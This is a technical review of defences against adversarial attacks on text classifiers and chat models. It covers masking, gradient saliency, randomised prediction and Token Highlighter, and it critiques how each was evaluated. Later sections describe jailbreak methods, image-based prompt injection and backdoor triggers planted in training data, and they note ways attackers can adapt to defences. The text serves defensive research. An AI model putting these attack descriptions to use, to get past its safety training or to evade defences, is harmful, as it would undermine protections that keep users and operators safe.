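The randomness in RSMI's predictions makes its measured robust accuracy lower than it would be if the attacker had to submit the final text again, since that text will often fail the second time. But it also raises the measured accuracy by making the search harder, because the attack takes one noisy score for each candidate and may discard a good replacement after an unlucky draw. An attacker who averaged several queries for each candidate could rank words more accurately and look for texts that fool RSMI reliably,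 but the standard attacks do not do this.

### Independent tests of RSMI

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested RSMI again as a baseline for their own defence. They attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word replacements, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They also included FreeLB++, a stronger version of FreeLB that Moon and colleagues had left out because of reported problems reproducing its results.

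Their own defence, DiffuseDef, adds noise to ten copies of the classifier's internal representation of a text, removes the noise with a layer trained for that purpose, and averages the results. It uses no masks. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks, with DiffuseDef built on a FreeLB++ classifier.

| Classifier and dataset | Undefended | FreeLB++ | RSMI | DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
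| BERT, AG News | 20.9% | 51.9% | 54.9% | 85.0% |
| BERT, IMDb | 8.8% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 83.0% |
| BERT, QNLI | 16.8% | 38.8% | 31.4% | 65.5% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 38.2% | 58.8% | 66.0% | 86.2% |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 17.6% | 40.7% | 74.3% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 23.1% | 27.2% | 34.0% | 63.5% |

RSMI again made a large gain on IMDb. With RoBERTa, it scored 77.9% under TextFooler, compared with the 73.4% that Moon and colleagues had reported. On the other two datasets, it scored about ten points lower than in the original tests, with 64.2% instead of 74.1% on AG News and 38.8% instead of 49.0% on QNLI. With BERT, RSMI was only three points ahead of FreeLB++ on AG News and seven points behind it on QNLI. Clean accuracy also fell more than in the original tests. On QNLI, it fell by 3.4 points with BERT and 3.5 with RoBERTa.

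Li, Zhou and colleagues limited the attacker more strictly than the original tests did. They capped the number of queries, the share of words the attacker could change and the loss of similarity to the original text, which should normally help the defender. For example, when *MaskPure* cut TextFooler's list of synonyms from 50 to 12 per word, the accuracy of an undefended BERT rose from 0.9% to 5.3% on one dataset and from 16.5% to 29.5% on another. The stricter limits therefore cannot explain why RSMI scored lower on AG News and QNLI. More likely causes are differences in training and the choice of the best run in the original tests.

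RSMI was no less effective on long IMDb reviews than on short ones. The other defences that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined failed more often as the reviews grew longer, because a longer text gives the attacker more words to change. FreeLB++ and InfoBERT stopped almost no attacks on reviews of more than 300 tokens. The mask may explain RSMI's result, since a long review has more context left after masking, but the experiment did not test the mask separately.

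DiffuseDef's results suggest that a defence doesn't need to mask influential words. It beat RSMI by 12 to 34 points in the table. With BERT, the version that Li, Zhou and colleagues built on RSMI did worse than the one built on FreeLB++ on all three datasets, by about two points on AG News, three on IMDb and ten on QNLI. Without averaging over noisy copies, DiffuseDef's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News fell from 84.5% to 64.2%.

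Some of DiffuseDef's advantage may again come from making the attacker's search harder. Li, Zhou and colleagues themselves attribute the many queries needed against RSMI and similar defences partly to random changes in the scores, which make vulnerable words harder to find. On AG News, TextFooler needed 680 queries on average to succeed against RSMI with BERT, 877 against DiffuseDef and 426 against FreeLB++. A high query count can mean that few replacements work, or that the attack often fails to identify the ones that do.

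All these tests use old attacks from TextAttack, a software library that, as Wang and Lin note, contains only methods from before 2021. Their own benchmark covers seven defences, but not RSMI.

### Masking rare words instead

Defensive Dual Masking, or DDM, uses the mask token in training and at prediction but chooses words without gradients. During training, Yang and colleagues insert mask tokens at the start of each text, equal in number to 20% of its length, and leave its words in place. At prediction, they mask the 20% of tokens that occurred least often in the training data, because attackers tend to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "perfect" with "spotless".

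Looking up word frequencies takes little compute. In the reported timings, DDM took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as plain BERT to process a test set, including the time spent choosing which words to mask. It needs only one masked copy of each text.

Yang and colleagues tested DDM on AG News, IMDb and two sets of short film reviews. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The table shows the accuracy they reported with BERT under attack, averaged over the four attacks.

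| Dataset | Undefended | RSMI | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 21.6% | 70.4% | 83.8% |
| IMDb | 8.4% | 55.7% | 80.5% |
| SST-2 | 13.0% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| MR (film reviews) | 15.2% | 50.4% | 62.5% |

DDM's advantage over RSMI is probably overstated, because Yang and colleagues seem to have tested DDM on texts that had been altered in advance. They selected 1,000 texts that "were successfully attacked" and measured accuracy on them. They also compared three ways of choosing the words to mask, counting the altered tokens that each caught and missed. In 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the two counts added up to the same total for all three methods, to within about two tokens. If the attack had run separately against each version of the defence, it would have made different changes each time and the totals would have differed.

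The origin of the RSMI figures is also unclear. Yang and colleagues took most of their baseline results from the original papers, but Moon and colleagues did not test RSMI on either set of short film reviews or with three of the four attacks. For RoBERTa under TextFooler, the figures on IMDb and AG News match the original ones. For BERT on AG News, however, Yang and colleagues list 71.7%, while Moon and colleagues reported 63.2% and Li, Zhou and colleagues measured 52.6%. If the RSMI figures come from attacks on RSMI itself and the DDM figures from ready-made texts, the comparison favours DDM for the same reason that LMAg looked so much better in its first test.

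Whether the attacker queries the defended classifier matters especially for a rule based on word frequency. When TextFooler attacks an undefended classifier, it gains nothing by avoiding rare synonyms, so its texts contain many words that DDM will mask. If it attacked DDM, a rare synonym would usually be masked and do little damage. The search would then favour common replacements, which the rule leaves visible, even if the attacker knew nothing about word frequencies.

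Yang and colleagues also asked larger language models to find and mask the suspicious words on their own. On 100 AG News items altered by TextFooler, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 rose from 70.9% to 89.9%. The improvement on IMDb was much smaller, from 91.4% to 92.9%, because GPT-3.5 was already accurate on the altered reviews.

Yang and colleagues found that the choice of words to mask made a large difference on the texts they used. They compared classifiers trained in the same way, with inserted masks, and varied only the masking at prediction. Under TextFooler, accuracy on AG News was 38.8% with no masking, 60.7% with random words masked and 82.3% with rare words masked. On IMDb, the three figures were 31.9%, 44.7% and 76.3%.

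Detecting the altered words more accurately helped further. On AG News under TextFooler, the frequency rule found 91.8% of the altered tokens. MLMD, GradMLMD's predecessor, which tests every word in turn, found 98.5%, and using it to choose the masks raised accuracy from 82.3% to 88.7%. Yang and colleagues did not include gradient saliency in their comparison.

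## How much of the gain comes from the mask itself

An RSMI classifier trains on masked text, adds noise to its hidden layers and masks the salient words in each new text. Any of these could explain why it resists attacks that defeat an ordinary classifier. Moon and colleagues ran two experiments that help to separate their effects. They left out the masking at prediction time in one, and in the other they removed the noise and compared gradient-chosen masks with random ones.

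### Switching off the mask at prediction

The table shows robust accuracy averaged over TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. The last column gives the share of RSMI's total gain that appeared only when the mask was switched on.

| Classifier and dataset | Undefended | RSMI without the mask | RSMI | Share of gain from the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 8.1% | 51.0% | 77.5% | 38% |
| BERT, IMDb | 11.3% | 50.1% | 65.1% | 28% |
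| RoBERTa, AG News | 51.1% | 76.1% | 81.5% | 18% |
| BERT, AG News | 43.9% | 71.2% | 75.1% | 13% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 35.0% | 43.8% | 56.6% | 59% |

On the film reviews and news items, most of the gain remained without the mask. The unmasked version had a higher average than each of the four rival defences, though it led by less than a point on QNLI. QNLI is also the only dataset where the mask accounted for more than half of the gain, which is unexpected for such short texts.

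The gain from the mask varies widely between attacks. For BERT on IMDb, the mask raised accuracy from 34.9% to 56.4% under TextFooler and from 58.4% to 80.2% under BAE, but only from 57.0% to 58.7% under PWWS. With 1,000 texts per test, a difference of up to about four points could be due to chance. That PWWS result and three results on AG News fall within this margin, though all 15 comparisons favour the mask. The mask can help against PWWS, since it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under that attack by 22 points on the same reviews.

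These figures measure only the effect of masking at prediction time. The unmasked version had still trained on texts with their most salient words hidden, which may have taught it to rely on more of the text. Moon and colleagues cite its results as support for the guarantee they derive from the noise, but those results also reflect the masked training and the gradients that RSMI adds to the embeddings during training. Testing a noisy classifier that had never trained on masked text would separate these effects, but they do not report such a test.

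The missing control could also change the estimate for the prediction-time mask. RSMI masks every training text, so a classifier given complete texts is seeing a kind of input it wasn't trained on. This mismatch did little harm on clean texts, where accuracy with and without the mask differed by at most 1.2 points. It might matter more under attack, and some of the mask's apparent benefit would then come from making the input resemble the training texts.

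Moon and colleagues also varied the noise and the number of masks separately. The settings and scores match those for RoBERTa on IMDb under TextFooler. With two masks, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the attack success rate from 35.3% to 24.2%. At the higher noise level, going from two masks to four cut it only to 21.0%, a change small enough to be sampling error. Both changes lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

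Moon and colleagues also compared the network's internal vectors for clean texts and their adversarial versions. In ordinary classifiers, the distance between the two stayed fairly constant up to the eighth of 12 layers and then grew quickly. In RSMI, it dropped at layers 1, 5 and 9, the layers with added noise. The researchers interpret the drops as the removal of adversarial noise. If that is right, the noisy layers account for at least part of the gain, because the mask acts on the text before it reaches any of them.

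### The sampling changes along with the mask

Removing the mask also changes how RSMI samples its predictions. If the first vote is inconclusive, the full system takes a second vote over 50 copies of the text with varying masks. Without masks, it can at most run the same text through the noisy network 50 times. The comparison therefore removes both the masking of salient words and the random variation in which of them are masked.

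Moon and colleagues do not specify how many passes the unmasked version made. In their timing test, that version took as long as an undefended classifier, which suggests a single pass. But the full system took only 3.5 times as long, roughly the time needed to compute the gradients and make one more pass. The timing test may therefore have left out the repeated passes for both versions.

A separate test of the two-step procedure suggests that the sampling matters a great deal. Under TextFooler, RSMI scored 74.1% with two-step sampling and 64% without it, using five copies of each text. Moon and colleagues do not name the dataset for these two figures, but 74.1% is exactly RoBERTa's score on AG News in their main results. The version with no mask scored 66.4% there:

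| RSMI with RoBERTa on AG News, under TextFooler | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mask at prediction | 66.4% |
| Gradient mask, no two-step sampling | 64% |
| Gradient mask with two-step sampling | 74.1% |

If the match is right, the gradient mask brought no improvement on AG News until RSMI also varied the mask's position. In that case, the whole 7.7-point advantage could come from the sampling. But the mask contributed least on AG News, so the result may not hold on IMDb, where the mask added 26 points for RoBERTa under the same attack.

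The sampling might improve the prediction, because varying the masks can hide altered words that a fixed rule would always miss, or it might only make the attacker's search harder. Moon and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that noise and changing masks together make it harder for an attack to estimate the best direction for changing the text.

BAE's query counts show that its search did change. On AG News, BAE averaged 203 queries per text against BERT without the mask and 573 with it, while the counts for TextFooler and PWWS rose by six and two. Unstable scores might explain BAE's increase. A greedy search keeps a change only if it beats the best score so far, so after one score that is high by chance, it keeps few later changes. The text then stays close to the original, and more of BAE's candidate words pass its similarity filter and need testing. Additional failed attacks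 can't explain the increase, because BAE already failed on 84% of the texts it attacked without the mask.

### How random scores mislead a search

Randomness can protect a classifier from a query attack even when it doesn't make the classifier's average prediction more robust. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a defence on this effect alone in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds Gaussian noise to the hidden layers of an existing classifier, with no masks and no retraining. They report that its robustness is close to that of the best published defences on two datasets.

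Their analysis starts from TextFooler's importance score, I = f(x) − f(x̃), where f is the classifier's score for the correct label, x is the text and x̃ is the text without the word. Suppose the defender adds noise with variance ν to a hidden layer, and write h for the layers up to that point and g for the rest. For small noise, the measured importance follows a bell curve centred on the true value I, with a variance of about

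ν × (‖∇g(h(x))‖² + ‖∇g(h(x̃))‖²)

The ranking becomes less reliable as the noise increases, or as the later layers respond more steeply to it.

Suppose, for example, that deleting one word lowers the score by 0.20 and deleting another lowers it by 0.15. If each score the attacker reads has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attack ranks the two words in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging 50 readings of each score cuts the error to about 0.007, and the attack then almost never ranks them wrongly. The same reasoning applies to an attacker choosing between two synonyms, and to random masks as well as hidden noise. Hoang and colleagues expect changes to the text itself to affect the output more, because words are discrete.

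Averaging predictions over more copies can test where a random defence's robustness comes from. Averaging should weaken the defence if its robustness comes from misleading the attacker's search, but should do no harm if the masks make the average prediction more robust.

Another way to keep randomness from misleading the search is to apply it only after the search ends. In one experiment, *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) makes random changes to finished adversarial texts, such as replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms. However, this only tests the defence on fixed examples.

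### Gradient masks against random masks

Moon and colleagues applied the averaging test to masking. They removed the noisy layers and the two-step sampling, so that the classifier always masked the same words in a given text. They compared it with a classifier that they had trained on randomly masked texts, which averages its predictions over several random masks. The table shows the attack success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

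| Masked words | Gradient mask | Random, 1 copy | Random, 5 copies | Random, 10 copies | Random, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 76.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 70.1% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 68.4% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

With a single copy, random masks beat the gradient mask in every row. With four masked words, for example, attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time against random masks and 81.3% against the gradient mask. The advantage disappeared as the number of copies grew, and with 50 copies random masks did slightly worse, with attacks succeeding 82.6% of the time. Moon and colleagues conclude that the robustness of random masking comes largely from confusing the attack. This fits the results well, since attack success rose with every increase in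 the number of copies.

Moon and colleagues say that random masks and noise strengthen RSMI by making the attacker's search harder, but they count the same effect against random masking. By the standard they apply to random masking, RSMI's two-step sampling needs more scrutiny than it received. Its second round averages over 50 copies, which should remove much of the randomness in the scores, though the masks can still change from one query to the next.

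Moon and colleagues also conclude that gradient-guided masking removes the attacker's changes, because the attack success rate with this masking tends to fall as the number of masks rises. The size of that fall depends on the success rate without a defence, which they do not give for this experiment. They do not name the dataset, the classifier or the attack either.

The dataset is probably IMDb, because attacks on random masks reached a 100% success rate, and on undefended classifiers only TextFooler and PWWS on IMDb come close, at 93.5% to 99.5%. The highest undefended rates on AG News and QNLI are 82.1% and 78.5%. Compared with the undefended IMDb baseline, masking one salient word achieved almost nothing, and masking five lowered the success rate by 13 to 19 points. If clean accuracy was about 92%, the classifier with five masks still labelled about 18% of the reviews correctly under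 attack. The full RSMI system labelled between 56% and 76% correctly under the same two attacks.

The difference between the effects of the mask and the noise is just as large. If the experiment used RoBERTa and TextFooler, four gradient masks alone cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 81.3%. RSMI without the prediction-time mask cut it to 49.6%, and the full system cut it to 21.1%. Adding the mask to the noisy classifier lowered the rate by 28 points, compared with 18 points for the mask alone. The mask may work better on a noisy classifier, or the two-step sampling may account for the difference.

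The downward trend is weak evidence that the gradient masks remove the attacker's words. It is uneven, with a higher success rate for three masks than for two. Random masks, averaged over 50 copies, show a similar fall, from 100% with one mask to 82.6% with four. They could rarely have hidden the altered words, because four random masks cover any particular token in a 250-token review only 1.6% of the time. Training on masked text, or ordinary variation between training runs, must explain the fall with random masks. Variation probably also explains why one more random mask raised the success rate by almost 14 points.

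Comparing the two methods with the randomness averaged out gives better evidence for using gradients. Attacks succeeded less often against the gradient mask than against 50 averaged random masks in all five rows, by between 1.3 and 15.5 points and by 7 on average. If the two were equally good, the chance of the gradient mask doing better in all five would be one in 32. Choosing words by gradient therefore probably helps modestly. Some of the benefit may come from training, because each classifier had trained with its own kind of mask, and hiding salient words makes the training task harder than hiding random ones does.

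A modest gain is consistent with the much better results on ready-made adversarial texts. In those tests, five masks could hide most of the altered tokens in a film review, and the attacker had no chance to look for replacements that the defence would leave unmasked.

### Masking, deleting or refilling

RTD-Guard, a detector by Zhu and colleagues, worked almost as well on AG News when it deleted or refilled the suspicious words instead of masking them. The table shows the share of attacks that each version missed when it rejected 10% of clean texts. TF-adj is TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency.

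| Treatment of the suspicious words | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |
| "Unknown" token | 2.2% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Deletion | 2.4% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Refilling with a language model | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0% |

Every version caught at least 95% of each attack. Zhu and colleagues conclude that detection depends on finding the right words, not on how the defender neutralises them. Still, the mask token missed slightly fewer PWWS and BAE attacks than any alternative.

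One example suggests that the defender need not find every altered word, because an attack can depend on the combined effect of its changes. An attacker had replaced 11 words in a news item about an Olympic cycling race, turning "road cycling" into "routing bicycles" and "medal" into "decorating". BERT labelled the result Science and Technology with 63% confidence. The detector's five masks hid four of the altered words and part of a fifth, leaving "routing bicycles" and "decorating" in place, and BERT went back to Sports with 98% confidence.

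Refilling the masked words mattered more when gradients chose them, as in GradMLMD, which did worse in every test without refilling. The quality of the refilling also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained GradMLMD's language model further on text from the same subject area, detection accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points.

These experiments all measured detection on texts prepared in advance. A defence that must also return a label may be more sensitive to how it treats the selected words. If an attacker has altered the word "hardly" in "the plot is hardly original", deleting it leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, whereas a mask token at least shows that a word is missing.

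## Jailbreak prompts, injected instructions and backdoor triggers

Chatbots and other text generators have no fixed set of labels, so a defender who wants to rank tokens by gradient needs a loss other than a classifier's. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model carry out a harmful request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. Unlike someone who swaps words to fool a classifier, the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing text or keep to a few synonyms. The attacker can add a role-play, a series of invented conversations or a suffix of apparent nonsense to the request.

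Defending a chatbot against jailbreak prompts is in one respect easier than defending a classifier. Masking a word in a film review helps only if the remaining words lead the classifier to the right label. A chatbot with safety training would probably have refused the request if it had appeared alone, so a defence may succeed just by disrupting the text around it.

### Shrinking the tokens behind an agreeing reply

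Successful jailbreaks often make the model begin its answer with words of agreement, such as "Sure, here's". Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, use this to define a loss. They fix an agreeing reply y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and compute

affirmation loss = −log P(y | prompt)

The influence of a prompt token is its gradient saliency, computed for this loss instead of the loss for a predicted label. The defence then works as follows:

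1. Compute the affirmation loss and its gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
2. Select the quarter of the prompt's tokens with the most influence.
3. Multiply their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1.
4. Generate the answer from the altered embeddings.

Setting β to 0 would effectively delete the tokens. Hu and colleagues shrink them instead because earlier work had found that deletion makes answers to ordinary prompts much worse. Shrinking also works without a mask token, which most chat models lack because they were trained to predict the next token rather than to fill gaps.

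The exact wording of the reply makes little difference. On one model, the average attack success rate stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% across three agreeing phrases, one of which was just "Here is".

Gradient saliency has no sign, so a token can score highly because it makes the model less likely to agree. The words of the harmful request might rank high for this reason, and shrinking them would hide what the model ought to refuse. This did not happen in three published examples of one type of attack, where the prompt ended in an optimised nonsense suffix and every selected token was in that suffix. In ordinary prompts, the method mostly picked words and punctuation that mark a question or a command, such as "How", "Please" and the question mark.

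Hu and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with 100 harmful requests and six jailbreak methods. A separate safety model judged whether each answer was unsafe. To measure usefulness, they gave the defended model 805 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and calculated its win rate, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to an older OpenAI model's.

| Defence on Vicuna | Attack success rate | Win rate |
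|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Shrinking random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% |
| Gradient Cuff | 40.8% | 73.8% |
| Self Reminder | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 35.2% | 48.1% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2% | 30.1% |

Gradient Cuff rejects prompts according to the value and slope of a loss based on refusals. Self Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly. SmoothLLM changes random characters in many copies of the prompt and combines the answers, while Semantic Smoothing does the same with summaries of the prompt. Only Semantic Smoothing stopped slightly more attacks than Token Highlighter, and it made the model far less useful. (The paper's text gives 24.3% for Gradient Cuff, but its rates under the six attacks average 40.8%.)

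The test appears to have used fixed examples, with jailbreaks prepared once against the undefended model. Another defence in the comparison was a filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. With this filter, five of the six attacks had exactly the same success rates as with no defence, which would be unlikely if each attack had been rerun against the filter.

### How much the choice of tokens matters

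Shrinking random tokens lowered the attack success rate by 18 points, and shrinking influential ones lowered it by 59, so about 30% of the reduction was possible without gradients. This comparison is much better evidence for choosing tokens by gradient than the comparison of masks in RSMI, although the attacker in RSMI could search against the defended classifier.

The comparison is not quite fair to random selection, which also did less harm to ordinary answers. A defender could use that spare usefulness to shrink more tokens or shrink them harder. The results for other settings of Token Highlighter allow a closer match:

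| Share of tokens shrunk | β | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| 25% | 0.4 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| 25% | 0.3 | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 33.5% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 8.0% | 58.8% |

With half of the tokens shrunk and β at 0.4, gradient selection had a win rate of 73.3%, within a point of the 74.3% for random selection. Its attack success rate was 33.5%, compared with 55.0% for random selection. Gradient selection still helps when ordinary answers are about equally good, but its advantage falls from 41 points to about 21.

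The table also shows that the method is sensitive to β. At 0.5, the defence had no effect on AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a fluent prompt, which succeeded 89% of the time. Lowering β to 0.3 reduced that rate to 1%. A defender has to find a suitable value for each model. Hu and colleagues used 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

Protection also varied by attack. The success rate fell from 85% to 5% for a well-known role-play template and from 87% to 14% for the optimised suffix. It fell less for PAIR (48% to 27%) and TAP (63% to 38%), which both use a second language model to rewrite each request as a plausible scenario. Influence may be spread more evenly across the words of such a prompt, so masking a quarter of the tokens would leave much of the scenario intact. With 100 prompts per attack, these rates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

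The LLaMA-2 results are weak evidence about the choice of tokens, because the attacks succeeded only 11.5% of the time without a defence. Token Highlighter let through 11 of 600 jailbreaks and random shrinking let through 18. In both models, answers to ordinary prompts were somewhat worse with gradient selection than with random selection. The same happened with classifiers, where the words with the largest gradients in clean text often carried its meaning.

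Attackers who adapted to Token Highlighter did better than those who did not. The method does not stop every attack, but it can show a developer which parts of a prompt influenced the model, as IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* demonstrates.

### Attention to the harmful request

In a later study, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tried to explain why shrinking works. They measured how much attention the model pays to the harmful request as it starts its answer:

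attention rate = attention to the request inside the jailbreak / attention to the request on its own

They calculated this rate for every attention head in four newer models of seven to nine billion parameters. On Gemma2-9B, with a 60-token suffix, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix optimisation to about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. The suffix stayed the same length, so the fall cannot simply be due to attention being spread over more text. In two other kinds of jailbreak, attention to the request also fell as the prompts became more effective.

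Hu and colleagues then applied Token Highlighter with β set to 1 (no shrinking), 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. As β fell, fewer attacks succeeded and the model's attention to the request recovered. This fits the idea that shrinking the attacker's tokens leads to refusals by restoring attention to the request, but does not prove it, since shrinking those tokens would also reduce their influence on the answer in every other way.

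This recovery doesn't require finding the right tokens, since SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random, showed the same pattern as its changes became heavier. Hu and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses no gradients or masks. It leaves the prompt unchanged and sharpens the attention scores, so that each head concentrates on fewer tokens.

The comparison of defences used jailbreaks that had already succeeded against each model, so the undefended success rate was 100% by design. Token Highlighter at β = 0.5 cut it to 48% on average, ranging from 25% on Gemma2 to 76% on Mistral-7B. Sharpened attention cut it to 51%. The average win rate on ordinary prompts was 82.9% with Token Highlighter, 80.7% with sharpened attention and 83.2% with neither.

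The 48% may not be the best Token Highlighter can do, because Hu and colleagues chose β to bring its success rate close to that of their new method, and β = 0.5 had also given Vicuna little protection. But the fall from 100% may overstate the benefit. The models' output is partly random, so some jailbreaks that succeeded once would have failed on a second try without a defence.

### Masking parts of an image

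Attackers can also use images to manipulate models that accept them. A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of embeddings, often called image tokens, and processes them together with the text. An attacker can change the pixels slightly to make the model produce text of the attacker's choosing, whatever the user asked. This is a form of prompt injection, in which material that the model should treat as data controls its behaviour.

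Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, first checked whether such an attack depends on the whole image. They replaced a short window of image tokens with zeros, moved the window along the sequence, and measured the attack's success at each position. The attack worked as well as before at most positions, but its success dropped sharply at a few narrow intervals. It depended on a small share of the tokens, even though it had altered pixels throughout the image.

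This experiment is close to the random-mask control that many of the text studies lack. It suggests that masking an arbitrary part of the image would usually fail, so the defender has to find the right part.

The obvious way to find the words that cause an attack is to compute the gradient of the attacker's whole output, but that requires generating the output first and then tracing gradients back through all of it. Using only the first word of the answer takes less computation, but fails when the attacker's output starts the same way as a normal answer.

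Suppose that the normal answer to a question about a picture is "I can see a bridge", and the attacker wants "I have forwarded your message". Both begin with "I". The gradient for the first word then mostly reflects why the model would start with "I" in any case. For the first token τ,

∇log P(τ) = ∇z_τ − Σ_v P(v) × ∇z_v

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model is almost certain of τ, the sum is nearly equal to ∇z_τ and the two terms cancel. What is left of the gradient contains little information about the words that follow, where the attack takes effect.

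Gradient Token Masking, the defence that Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose, avoids output probabilities. It uses h₁, the vector in the model's last hidden layer from which the model predicts its first word, and scores image token j by

s_j = ‖∇_{e_j} ‖h₁‖₂‖₂

The inner norm is the length of h₁, and the outer norm measures how fast that length changes with the token's embedding e_j. The defence sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero and generates the answer from the rest. Masking more than 5% stopped few further attacks and made ordinary answers worse.

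### Why the hidden-state score works only in part

Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer a proof that their score ranks tokens nearly as the gradient of the attacker's full output does. The proof assumes that the rest of the output depends on the image mainly through h₁. In a standard transformer, however, the last layer's output at one position only determines the token chosen there. Later tokens depend on that token and on the inputs to each layer, not on h₁ itself. The proof also assumes, without giving a reason, that h₁ would have to move in its own direction to make the attacker's text more likely. The score may still be useful, because the computations that produce h₁ also affect later tokens, but experiments are needed to show that it is.

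In the main comparison, the attack success rate was 0.91% with either score when the attack changed the first word. When the first word matched the normal answer, the rate was 30.91% with the first-token gradient and 24.55% with the hidden-state score. These percentages fit a test of 110 prompts, which would mean 34 successful attacks against 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A larger test gives firmer support. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran two recent jailbreaks that steer the start of the answer, using what appears to be 520 harmful requests:

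| Attack | No defence | First-token gradient | Hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | 71.5% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| JPS | 97.7% | 31.5% | 20.2% |

The hidden-state score improves on the first-token gradient but does not remove the weakness it was designed to fix. An attack whose first word matches the normal answer still gets through far more often than one whose first word differs.

The defence worked very well on most other ready-made images. One set of attacks had five goals, such as making the model reveal private information or refuse to answer, and succeeded between 91% and 99.6% of the time on three undefended models. With masking, the average success rate was between 0% and 1.6%. Attacks that changed the wording of the prompt as well as the image were harder to stop. Two of them succeeded at least 98% of the time without masking, and 25% and 10% of the time with it. The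 mask covers only image tokens, so it leaves the attacker's wording in place.

The defence adds little time, with an answer taking 3.50 seconds on average, compared with 3.28 without it. Its effect on usefulness is less clear. The main text describes virtually no loss on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, but an appendix gives scores of 62.3 without the defence and 56.8 with it. On a test of very small objects in large pictures, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. These are substantial losses on ordinary images, though the researchers had feared a much larger one on small objects, which might occupy only a few tokens.

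DiffPure, an older defence that adds noise to the whole image and then removes it with a second model, stopped all of these injection attacks. It also made text in the images unreadable, so the defended model could no longer add up prices on a menu or follow a labelled diagram. Masking a few tokens usually left such text legible. Attackers who designed their images to account for the mask were more successful than these results suggest.

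### Triggers planted in training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a trigger, such as a particular word or short sentence, into some of the training texts and changes their labels to a target label. The trained classifier behaves normally on clean texts but gives the target label whenever the trigger appears.

AttDef, a defence described by Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, looks for the trigger among the words that contribute most to the prediction. It works in three stages:

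1. ELECTRA, the model trained to spot replaced tokens, checks the text. If no token looks out of place, the classifier labels the text as usual.
2. Otherwise, AttDef computes how much each token contributed to the prediction and selects those above a threshold.
3. It replaces the selected tokens with mask tokens and has the same classifier label the result.

The contribution scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted label's score among the units of the last layer, then back through each earlier layer to the tokens. This estimates how much each token contributed, whereas the gradient norm measures sensitivity. Li, Wu and colleagues did not compare the two methods, and they leave other attribution methods to future work.

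AttDef has been tested on BERT classifiers in two situations. In one, the defender has both the classifier and the poisoned training data, so AttDef can scan the training texts, list the words that repeatedly score highly with the same label, and mask those words in later texts. In the other, the defender has only the classifier and must judge each text separately.

With the training data, the defence cut the attack success rate by an average of 79.97 percentage points, from about 99% to about 19%. Without the training data, it cut the rate by an average of 48.34 points, to about 51%. The abstract describes these two figures as average accuracy, but the detailed results show that they are falls in the attack success rate. Accuracy on clean texts fell by 2.9 points with the training data and 1.7 points without it.

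### Why a fixed trigger is easier to find than a synonym

The gap between the two results shows one advantage of looking for a fixed trigger, which is that a defender can combine evidence from many texts. If the scores picked out the trigger in only 30% of poisoned texts, it would still come up 300 times in 1,000 such texts, always with the same label, while most innocent words would come up far less often. An attacker who swaps synonyms can use different words in every text, so the defender can't compile a list of recurring words.

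The classifier has also learned in training that the trigger determines the label, as in the planted-token test of Bastings and colleagues, whereas it has not learned this about a synonym substituted by an attacker.

Masking a trigger also does less damage than masking a substituted synonym. The attacker added the trigger to a complete text, so masking it leaves every original word in place, whereas masking a synonym leaves a gap where the classifier may have needed the original word. Finally, an attacker who planted a fixed trigger cannot change it after training, while one who swaps synonyms can keep trying until one escapes the mask.

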